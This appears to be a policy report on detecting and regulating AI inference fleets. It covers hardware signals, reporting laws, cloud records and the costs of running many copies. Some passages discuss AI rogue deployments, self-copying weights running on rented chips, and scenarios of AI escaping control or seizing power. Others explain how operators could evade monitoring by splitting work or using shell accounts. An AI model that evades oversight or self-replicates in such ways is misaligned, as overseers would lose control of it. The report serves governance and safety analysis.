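A current probe might measure speed more directly, by detecting each pass through the model. In ordinary generation, each pass writes one token per copy, so a copy that writes 60 or 750 tokens per second needs that many passes per second. A facility meter that takes ten readings a second is much too slow to detect individual passes. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe responds to frequencies from 34 Hz upwards, which covers both speeds, but they did not try to use it this way. Counting passes would underestimate the speed of a model that uses speculative decoding, because each pass can then produce several tokens.

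The type of chip is easier to check. Inspectors would notice racks of Cerebras wafers, which customers buy for their speed. They would learn less from ordinary AI chips, which can run either many slow copies of a model or fewer fast ones.

Inspectors might be able to detect a fleet of cooperating copies by comparing how much text a site generates with how much it sends out. A chatbot service sends much of its text to customers, while copies that work together mostly write for each other. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, or roughly half a terabyte of text, but a proof several hundred pages long takes up only about a megabyte. A site that generates a lot of text and sends out very little might therefore be running an internal fleet, but it might also be generating training data or running a reasoning model that hides its long thinking from customers. Cankaya and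 colleagues are working on taps for the cables between machines inside a cluster, which might show whether copies exchange text. Nobody has yet shown that inspectors could recognise a cooperating fleet this way.

Quality is the hardest of the three to detect, because no physical measurement shows how good the thinking is. Better training made DeepSeek's V4-Pro more capable between April and August, but both versions would need the same memory and nearly the same energy per token at the same speed and batch size. A larger model takes up more memory and uses more energy per token, which inspectors could measure, but many large models are not especially capable. Longer thinking produces more tokens per task, but to count them inspectors would have to know where one task ends and the next begins.

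Examiners could learn about quality by testing the model. Re-running can confirm that the model the company submits for testing is the one it uses. But the examiners must also be able to check the model's answers. That is already difficult in expert-level physics, where Chandra and colleagues at first marked some of Astra's correct answers wrong.

The other option is to read the text. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses software that would scan every prompt, answer and tool call for signs of forbidden research. This could detect such research by a single copy of a model, or even in a single question, without measuring how capable the model is. It would also be much more intrusive than a power meter, because it would examine everything that ordinary users write. It only works on chips that inspectors already monitor. Because inference needs so few chips, the paper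 concludes that governments could have high confidence in the method only if it covered virtually all of the relevant clusters.

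## What must AI companies and cloud providers report?

Unlike power meters and satellites, a developer's own records show how many copies of a model it ran, how fast each copy generated text and which chips it used. A government could ask for these figures, but as of December 2026 none of the main AI rules in the European Union, the United States or China requires them. The EU, California and New York use training compute to decide which models to cover, then require information mostly about risks, tests and accidents.

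### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. It must also document the compute and time used for training and the model's known or estimated energy use. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model, order a company to restrict it, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

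The Act's threshold does not count inference compute, but inference can matter under the Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that signatories must update their report on a model when its abilities change materially, and that the Code lists an "increase in inference compute" as one possible cause. A company that let its model run a hundred times longer on each problem might therefore have to tell the Commission, though the company itself judges whether the change is material. On the Code's documentation form, developers also report how much compute the model uses on a benchmark inference task, but this figure does not show how many copies are running.

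*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls it an open question whether the Act covers a model that only its developer uses. Kwon and Casper think the Act covers most such models, because it applies to AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use", and one of its recitals (explanatory notes) treats a model built into such a system as being on the market. But the same recital excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A fleet of copies working on pure mathematics might qualify for this exception, but one writing the code for the company's next commercial model probably would not.

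Even if the Act applies, Kwon and Casper find that regulators would learn little about an internal model. The Code requires detailed reports only for models placed on the market. For other models, regulators mainly receive a general description of the company's safety processes.

### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect in January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of SB 53's wording and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most duties fall on "large" developers, which have trained or begun to train such a model and have annual revenues above $500 million.

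Of the laws Kwon and Casper compared, they consider these two the most explicit attempts to deal with internal use. Every three months, a large developer must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. The laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping to make weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

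Neither law requires the summary to give the number of copies, their speed or the hardware they run on. Developers must also explain how they review risks before using a model "extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". OpenAI's use of 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours may or may not qualify. The states receive summaries without the underlying data, and Kwon and Casper note that neither law provides an independent way to check them. Developers can also change their reporting schedule. New York's regulator must agree to the change, but in California the developer only has to choose a reasonable schedule and tell the state in writing.

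Both laws leave out some important cases. If McCandlish's figure is right, most of the Claude models released in 2026 are not legally frontier models, because their training took less than 10^26 FLOP. Someone who runs downloaded or stolen weights is not a frontier developer either, since both laws define developers by the training they do. A developer has to report the theft of its weights as a safety incident only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a late amendment to the bill limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. The theft might therefore never be reported if the thief used the weights quietly.

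New York also requires large developers to register. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the state opened the register in November, with registration due by 1 January. Each company must give its names, addresses, major owners and three contacts, but nothing about its chips. However, the Act also requires companies to include anything else the regulator asks for, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls the regulator's rulemaking power broad. New York may therefore be able to ask for hardware figures without a new law.

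The state is still hiring the staff to use these powers. Its AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Its attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit in November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

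Congress could also override the states. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would suspend state AI laws for three years. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), published in September, describes a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws but let the federal government block unsafe models. Depending on its details, a federal law could remove the quarterly summaries without replacing them.

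### Washington and Beijing

President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. It also required owners of computing clusters above 10^20 FLOP/s to report where the clusters were and how much computing power they had. That threshold corresponds to 100,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 100 MW. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

His own order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), tells the National Security Agency to use classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones the order covers. It does not count training or inference compute. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

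A test of ability comes closer to measuring a quality advantage than a FLOP count does, since it could identify a small model that is unusually good at hacking. But the test covers only hacking, and the timing of early access depends on a planned release date, which doesn't exist if the developer never releases the model.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from September 2025, would go further by letting the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and weights. Kwon and Casper argue that officials can't request material about a system they don't know exists. The bill bans deploying a model without complying, but the ban applies only when the model leaves the developer's custody, so a company could break the rules internally for years without anyone finding out.

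China's main rules for generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The Measures have no compute threshold, and they exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. They would therefore not cover a Chinese company's internal fleet of AI systems.

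| Rules | What brings a model under them | What the government learns about internal use | Copies, speed or hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training above 10^25 FLOP | Coverage unclear; mainly a description of safety processes | Training compute, training time and energy, but not copies or their speed |
| California SB 53 | Training above 10^26 FLOP | Quarterly risk summaries | Not required |
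| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Training above 10^26 FLOP | Quarterly risk summaries | Not required, though the regulator may be able to ask |
| US order of June 2026 | Classified hacking tests | Nothing required | Not required |
| China's Interim Measures | Being offered to the public | Nothing required | Not required |

### Cloud companies as a checkpoint

Governments could also get information from the companies that rent out the chips. In the best-known case for this, *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues argue that cloud companies can help regulators by securing models, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing rules. A cloud company already has to know who each customer is, which chips they use and for how many hours in order to bill them.

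These records are enough to estimate training compute without looking at the customer's data. For example, a bill for 10,000 H100s over 30 days means the customer could have trained a model with about 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold. The cloud company could report the customer as soon as the total approached that threshold. A rule requiring such reports would cover a large part of the frontier, because many of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use belong to other companies. It would work less well for Google, which owns its data centres and would have to report on itself.

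In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models that could be used for cyberattacks. That proposal rested partly on Biden's executive order, which has since been revoked. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department apply export controls to foreigners who use restricted chips through the cloud. After that vote, the bill still needed the Senate's approval. Neither proposal would make cloud companies count the copies of a model that a customer runs.

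### Renting chips and buying tokens

A customer can rent chips and run a model on them, or buy tokens from a company that runs the model itself. The two kinds of seller see very different things.

A company that rents out chips sees the size of the order. On the central estimate used earlier, a fleet of 10,000 digital workers needs about 670 H100-equivalents, which cost roughly $1 million a month at $2 per chip-hour. That is a large order, but a start-up with a popular chatbot could have the same bill. A single very capable copy on one eight-chip server costs about $11,500 a month, and the same server could run one fast copy or hundreds of slow ones for that price. Only an order for unusual hardware, such as Cerebras wafers, would suggest that the customer wants speed.

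A company that sells tokens sees much more, because every request passes through its software. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined the public documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. These companies record how many tokens each request reads and writes, and count hidden reasoning tokens separately. They also link requests to an account and, to varying degrees, record which region served them. With the start and end times of requests, a seller could work out how fast each copy writes and how many run at once.

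| | Seller of chip time | Seller of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A large fleet | A large order, with an unknown purpose | Many simultaneous requests from one account |
| A fast copy | Perhaps an unusual type of chip | The speed of each reply, and any charge for fast mode |
| A very capable copy | One ordinary server | The model's name, the length of its thinking and the text itself |

Past fleets suggest how much token use would stand out to a provider. Anthropic's enzyme search ran about 950 agents and used 215.6 million tokens in 21.5 hours, or about 167,000 a minute. Ansari reports that Anthropic limits its newest customers to 30,000 input tokens a minute and allows up to 10 million on a higher tier. Even if all the search's tokens had been input, it would have used less than 2% of the higher limit, so a fleet of that size could look like an ordinary business customer. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes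 agents wrote about 25 million tokens a minute. Agents usually read more than they write, so an outside customer would probably have needed a special arrangement to run them, and the seller would have known about it.

A single hard question is much less noticeable. GPT-6 Astra's physics calculations averaged about 18,000 output tokens and $2.33 each. In the seller's records, one would look like the long requests that many students and programmers send to a strong model. Someone or some program would have to read the question to learn that it was unusual.

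The largest agent fleets described in this report belonged to the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies presumably have detailed records of what those agents did, but current laws don't require them to report the token counts.

### Ansari's review of twenty methods

Ansari rated twenty ways to govern inference. Six monitor what a model is doing, seven verify that records are true, and seven restrict what the model or its user can do. Fifteen build on technology that at least one major company already uses commercially, such as token counts, customer accounts, rate limits, output filters and procedures for cutting off a customer.

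Some of the other five would help most with the problems in this report. Logging which experts a mixture-of-experts model uses, which could help to classify the model's work, is probably two or three years away. Cryptographic evidence that a reply came from a particular model running in a secure part of a chip is probably just as far off, at least as a feature of ordinary AI services. Two other kinds of proof need perhaps five to ten years of research. Ansari rates measuring each request's energy use as speculative, because none of the companies offers it.

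"In use" is a weaker claim than it sounds, because companies built these tools to send bills and stop abusive customers. Ansari therefore also asked how well each method would work against a developer, an operator, a user or someone who retrains the model, each with low, medium or high resources. These are the results for users, and for a state that operates the model itself:

| Who is trying to evade the rules | Methods rated adequate (of 20) |
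|---|---|
| User with few resources | 13 |
| User with moderate resources | 6 |
| User with the resources of a state | 3 |
| Operator with the resources of a state | 0 |

A state that runs a model on its own chips doesn't have to go through anyone else's accounts, filters or logs. Ansari rates 17 of the 20 methods inadequate against such a state and three partly effective: secure-chip evidence, signed records of the tools an agent uses, and rate limits. The rating for rate limits seems generous, because Ansari reasons that even a state must use commercial platforms to reach commercial scale, and a state with its own data centre may not need them.

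The ratings are largely one person's judgement. A second rater scored seven of the methods on how close they are to commercial use, matching the first rater on five and differing by one point on the other two. That check supports the count of fifteen methods in use, but not the ratings against different kinds of evader. The zero doesn't depend much on fine judgements, though, because most of the methods rely on the operator's cooperation.

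Ansari also points out that existing compute thresholds take no account of inference, although the EU's Code of Practice does mention inference as a reason to update a report. In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi proposes building on the Code by having developers declare the longest reasoning a customer can request in one call, test for dangerous abilities at that setting, and keep the full reasoning for high-risk uses. These changes would reveal more about how long a model reasons than about how many copies run at once. A company could stay within its declared limit per call while running a million calls at once, and Caparelli Piochi acknowledges that one agent's task can involve hundreds of calls.

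### Splitting the work and keeping it at home

Sellers' records are most useful when one seller sees the whole job. A customer who divides 670 H100-equivalents equally among ten cloud companies would spend about $100,000 a month at each. No company would see the total unless they shared records, and comparing customers' names would not reveal it if the customer used several shell companies. Someone buying tokens could also split a job among several accounts. Six new accounts at 30,000 tokens a minute each would be enough to match the average rate of Anthropic's enzyme fleet, if their owner kept the seller from linking them.

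One drawback of splitting a job is that the copies need a way to share their results. This matters little when each copy works on its own problem, as in OpenAI's October mathematics project. Ansari also describes networks that divide a single request among computers in different places, so that no machine runs the whole model. This would be slow for a very large model, because every token would have to cross the internet, but an owner who can wait may accept the delay.

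Someone who runs an open model on their own hardware, such as an eight-chip server, has no account or token log with a seller, and no cloud company can cut them off. Caparelli Piochi accepts that declaring a reasoning limit works only where a provider controls the hardware, and suggests that developers of open models publish the information with the weights instead. Regulators would then know what a model can do with long thinking, but not who is running it.

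Borders cause similar problems. Ansari describes a request that starts in one country, goes to a company based in a second, and runs on chips from a third in a data centre in a fourth, so each government sees a different part. But Ansari notes that countries without large data centres have little influence over training, so rules about how people use models may be the only ones they can enforce.

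### Early warning, privacy and trade secrets

Kwon and Casper make a good case for asking about internal use. When a company releases a model, customers, journalists and rivals quickly discover what it can do, but none of them can examine a model that is only used inside the company. Internal models may also have fewer safeguards and more access to the company's systems, and developers use them to build the next generation. Kwon and Casper compare AI oversight with that of nuclear power, where inspectors work on site, and medicine, where companies must submit trial plans and results before they sell a drug. AI regulators, by contrast, usually learn most after a release or an accident.

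The objections depend on what the government wants to see. Reading customers' requests would be highly intrusive, because people ask AI about their health, their legal problems and their business plans. Ansari says this would be more like monitoring communications than collecting financial reports, and that it is unclear whether privacy laws allow monitoring in enough detail to enforce rules. Companies have also promised some customers not to keep their data. OpenAI normally keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, but approved customers can choose to have none of their content retained. A rule that required sellers to store every request would break such promises and create a store of data that thieves would want to steal.

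Token counts are less sensitive, but they can still reveal trade secrets. A rival who knew how many tokens a company used internally, and on which chips, could estimate its research budget and perhaps the size of its unreleased models. California and New York already keep internal-use summaries confidential, which would reduce this risk, but a leak could still harm the company. Complying with new rules also takes staff time, especially when the rules are vague. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act, she objected that it would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Kwon and Casper likewise warn that a badly drawn line between research and internal use could burden ordinary experiments.

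These objections are much weaker against reporting a short list of numbers than against giving access to the text. Companies that sell tokens already count them, so reporting how many their own staff and agents use should take little extra work. But even a large fleet would not stand out in a single total. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate is that OpenAI produced about 19 trillion tokens a day, or 1,700 trillion in three months. The 130 billion tokens of the Navier–Stokes effort would be less than 0.01% of the three-month total. A regulator would need the company to list its largest internal projects separately to notice such a fleet, with the number of copies, their speed and the chips they used.

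## Which advantages would be noticed, and at what size?

Reporting rules only reach owners the authorities already know about. To find others, investigators need some outward sign of the hardware, which depends mostly on the number of chips. The table shows what sites of four sizes could do and how likely outsiders would be to find them. It assumes 15 digital workers per H100-equivalent, with a range of 1 to 600, and 40% utilisation for training.

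| H100-equivalents | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 100 kW | 1 MW | 10 MW | 100 MW |
| Digital workers | 1,500 | 15,000 | 150,000 | 1.5 million |
| Range | 100–60,000 | 1,000–600,000 | 10,000–6 million | 100,000–60 million |
| Does one fast copy fit? | Yes, at about 500 tokens per second | Yes, at about 1,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Does one very capable copy fit? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
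| Largest training run in nine months | About 10^24 FLOP | About 10^25 | About 10^26 | About 10^27 |
| Would outsiders find the site? | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Probably, unless the owner hides it | Almost certainly, unless the owner hides it very well |

A copy of a very capable model fits at every size considered here, because it mainly needs memory. A hundred H100-equivalents could be twelve eight-chip H200 servers, which together have about 13.5 TB of memory, enough for a model ten times as large as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

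The chance of discovery changes most at around 10,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the smallest size that satellite images have reliably revealed. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* describes a site about twice that size, with 20,000 H100-equivalents and 16 MW of computing equipment. At 15 workers per chip, it could run about 300,000 digital workers. In the satellite images, three buildings look complete, and a fourth has 17 cooling units on its roof although its shell is unfinished. But this is an easy case, because permits and public statements also helped Epoch AI describe the site.

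Smaller sites have many more lookalikes. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 100 kW, many times the number above 10 MW. Someone looking for a hidden site with 1,000 chips might therefore have to check thousands of ordinary data centres, as well as other buildings with similar cooling equipment.

The training row will also change. If the compute needed to train a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, a training run that now needs 10,000 chips will need 1,000 in about two years. Satellites would then be unlikely to reveal the training site.

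### A developer using its own data centres

About 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of a plan for a US–China agreement on AI. But Epoch AI warns, in a passage quoted by 404 Media, that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it or how much.

Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for OpenAI is 480,000 H100-equivalents. One percent of that, or 4,800 chips, could run about 70,000 digital workers (with a range of about 5,000 to 3 million). The central estimate is seven times the combined staff of the frontier AI companies. These chips would draw about 5 MW, or 0.25% of the 1.9 GW that OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

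The fleet would also be hard to notice in a company's accounts. At $2 per chip-hour, 4,800 chips cost about $21 million for 90 days. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so the fleet would have added about 0.2% to that spending.

Even a fleet with all three advantages might use only a small share of a developer's chips. In April 2025, Dean forecast that by the end of 2027 a leading AI company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its compute. Dean expected the company to use about 35% for research experiments and 13% to serve customers, with most of the rest going to training and data generation. Dean acknowledges that this breakdown is a best guess. If it is roughly right, a company could run such a fleet in a well-known data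 center without noticeably changing the building's power draw.

Outsiders can learn more if the company gives them access. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For the study, METR also received unpublished information about how the companies used these models. A regulator could ask for similar information, but would need either the companies' cooperation or a law that requires them to provide it.

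### A state with an undeclared site

A state that wants a secret data centre has to obtain the chips, put them somewhere and supply them with power. Investigators might notice any of these steps.

Chip smuggling to China gives some idea of how often people notice diverted chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) bases its estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents partly on court cases and news reports, which together allege the diversion of nearly 300,000. Two alleged schemes account for about 250,000 of these, and ten smaller cases for about 28,000. Courts have not yet ruled on many of the allegations. To account for undiscovered smuggling, Epoch AI assumed that investigators and reporters detect about a quarter of diverted compute, with a range of 10% to 80%. It based this assumption on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, not on measurements of chip smuggling.

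Large purchases also attract more attention than small ones. According to the same report, a $120 million order was big enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia, while many sellers in China handled only dozens of chips a month.

*Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports an estimate that the US and Chinese governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips under an agreement. The estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario. If the world has about 20 million H100-equivalents, the 1.5% still hidden would be 300,000. They would draw 300 MW, so the owner would need at least 30 sites to keep each at or below 10 MW.

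The AI Futures Project calculates that a country secretly using these chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Rodriguez and Cox report that a project with smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the projects the agreement allows. These forecasts are about developing much better AI, but a state could use existing models much sooner. With 300,000 H100-equivalents, it could run about 4.5 million digital workers.

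In nine months, the same chips could also train a model using nearly 3 × 10^27 FLOP, more than five times Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute, though spreading the run over dozens of sites would reduce that total. A hidden project could therefore matter even if it were too small to win a race to superintelligence.

Investigators would have fewer ways to search in an uncooperative country. Koopmanschap and Barten note that surveillance aircraft, unlike satellites, need access to the country's airspace. They cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, which could run 150,000 to 1.5 million digital workers on the central estimate.

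### Copied weights on rented chips

A model could also run on rented chips without its developer's permission if someone stole the weights or an AI system copied itself. METR judged it plausible that AI agents inside the companies it studied were able to set up a small "rogue deployment", and had a reason to. In a rogue deployment, agents keep working on their own while nobody knows about them.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that a catastrophically dangerous model could very likely run on a cluster that nobody monitors, because frontier models are relatively small. Even if the weights reached only a few people, verifying that nobody had copied them again would be extremely difficult.

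The amount of hardware such copies could obtain depends largely on money. About 10 million H100-equivalents were running outside the five leading developers at the end of 2025, though many were not for rent. These are the costs at $2 per chip-hour:

| H100-equivalents | Rent per month | Digital workers at 15 each |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | $11,500 | 120 |
| 100 | $144,000 | 1,500 |
| 1,000 | $1.4 million | 15,000 |
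| 10,000 | $14 million | 150,000 |
| 100,000 | $144 million | 1.5 million |

Many small businesses could afford one server. The largest fleet in the table would cost about 4% of what Anthropic now spends on compute and infrastructure. That is far more than most organisations could afford, and it would make the renter a major customer of any cloud company.

Satellites would not help here, because the data centre already exists and would look the same with a different customer. The cloud company is better placed to notice, since it can see how quickly a customer's orders grow. The original developer may also notice something unusual in its own systems. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on using public information to detect a loss of control over AI, describes a hypothetical case in which researchers notice abnormal resource use and try to isolate the system, but several copies are already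 running elsewhere.

### How speed shortens the time to react

Faster copies don't necessarily need a larger site, but they can get more done before anyone checks on them. The amount of work that fits between two checks is easy to estimate:

**work done between checks, in days at standard speed = days between checks × speed-up**

California requires reports on risks from internal use roughly every 90 days. In that time, a copy running continuously at the 14-fold maximum speed-up of OpenAI's ultrafast mode would produce as much text as a standard copy produces in about 3.5 years.

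Task completion speeds up less than text generation. At the 5.6-fold speed-up that Cerebras measured on professional tasks, an AI would do about 1.4 years of standard-speed work in 90 days. In mathematics, it could do closer to 3.5 years of work in that time.

To allow no more than 90 days of standard-speed work between reports, a regulator would need a report every 16 days at the measured speed-up, or about every six days at the maximum. Similarly, at the measured speed-up, five and a half months of standard-speed work could fit into a 30-day period of early access to a model, such as the one in the US order of June 2026.

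Even frequent reports may be too slow for a short project. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. If they had started on the first day of a 90-day reporting period, a report at the end of that period would have arrived about 86 days after they finished. To learn about such a project in time to intervene, a regulator would need notice before it began or an alert while it was running.

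An AI's speed has little effect on warnings that come before its chips are running. A large data centre takes months or years to build, and observers can see its cooling equipment arrive during construction. Overseers can also use fast models to check logs for problems. But courts, ministers and company boards can't make decisions 14 times faster to keep up with the AI.

### Are fleets visible and single copies hidden?

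The common claim that a large fleet is easy to notice, while a single very capable copy is not, is mostly true of fleets of millions in undeclared sites. On the central estimate, two million digital workers need about 130,000 H100-equivalents, which draw 130 MW. A single site of that size would be very hard to hide. Its owner could divide the chips among smaller buildings, but would still have to obtain all 130,000, about 13% of the roughly one million that Koopmanschap and Barten think would be left unaccounted for.

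The number of workers each chip can run is uncertain enough to change whether satellites could detect a workforce of two million. At 80 workers per H100-equivalent, the figure calculated earlier for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that workforce would need 25,000 chips, which is above the satellite limit. At 600, the top of the range, it would need about 3,300 chips and could fit in a building that satellites might miss.

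The claim is wrong about fleets of thousands, which are almost as hard to find from outside as a single copy. A site for ten thousand digital workers would draw about 0.67 MW, about a fifteenth as much as the smallest site that satellites reliably find. A few servers could probably have handled Anthropic's enzyme search, which used about 950 agents.

It is also wrong about large fleets in data centres that serve the public. Anyone watching OpenAI's buildings would see busy data centres whether or not they were running 70,000 digital workers. An undeclared site running only 10,000 might be more noticeable, because a neighbour or an inspector could at least ask why it was there.

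For a single very capable copy, the claim leaves out the training run that produced the model. A new site built to train a model with 10^26 FLOP in about nine months would be close to the satellite limit, and one built for a run as large as Grok 4's would be much larger. The training site may therefore be easy to find, even though the chips that later run one copy may fit in an office.

This helps more with the first copy than with later ones, which need no further training. Large developers also train new models in data centres they already have, so satellites may show nothing unusual. A meter like the one Kimpson and colleagues propose could show that training is under way, but not whether the resulting model will be exceptional. If McCandlish's figure for the 2026 Claude models is right, the training run itself may be too small to attract attention.

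Outsiders are good at noticing many chips in an unexpected place, whatever advantage those chips provide, but much worse at noticing an unexpected use of chips they already know about.

### Could a few copies do great harm without growing?

If a few very capable copies needed more compute before they could do serious damage, people might notice them trying to get it. Some researchers doubt that this warning would come. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a single powerful AI system let loose might be impossible to bring back under control. In one of its scenarios, the system gains a physical presence by taking over robots, so it doesn't need to rent thousands of extra chips.

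The low cost of recent scientific results supports this concern. One server could probably have produced most of the results priced earlier, and the answer to a hard problem may be only a few pages long. If a dangerous idea were as cheap to find and easy to use, the copy could finish its work before it needed more hardware, and switching off the server afterwards would not remove the idea.

The case for a later warning is that causing serious harm usually requires someone to obtain materials, build things or overcome people trying to stop them. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a system that spreads copies across many data centres and diverts money to larger projects, which would create records at banks and cloud companies. In one threat model in *Signals in the Noise*, an agent does significant harm by accumulating compute, labour, money, energy and physical infrastructure.

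Growing from one server to 10,000 chips would raise the monthly rent from $11,500 to $14 million, which someone would have to earn or steal. Until then, the copies would be heavily outnumbered. One server supports about 120 digital workers on the central estimate, while each of the leading developers could run millions, and defenders could use models at least as capable as the stolen one.

Unusual growth would not prove that a system was dangerous. *The Closing Window* notes that some AI systems that can spread by themselves might be far from capable of large-scale harm. Most cloud customers who suddenly rent more chips are successful businesses. A cloud provider would need other evidence, such as a false identity or an unexplained source of money, to distinguish a dangerous AI system from these businesses.

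Growth in compute is a plausible warning sign of an attempt to seize and hold power over a country, since that would probably take a long effort against opponents who adapt. A single cyberattack or the discovery of dangerous biological knowledge may take much less compute, so growth in compute might not give warning of either. No experiment has established how much compute a catastrophe would require, and the amount probably falls as models improve.

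Growth is also a weak signal at first. Going from one server to 100 chips adds nearly 1,400 digital workers, but the resulting bill of $144,000 a month is ordinary for a technology company. A state or developer that already has 10,000 chips could run 150,000 digital workers without buying or renting more.
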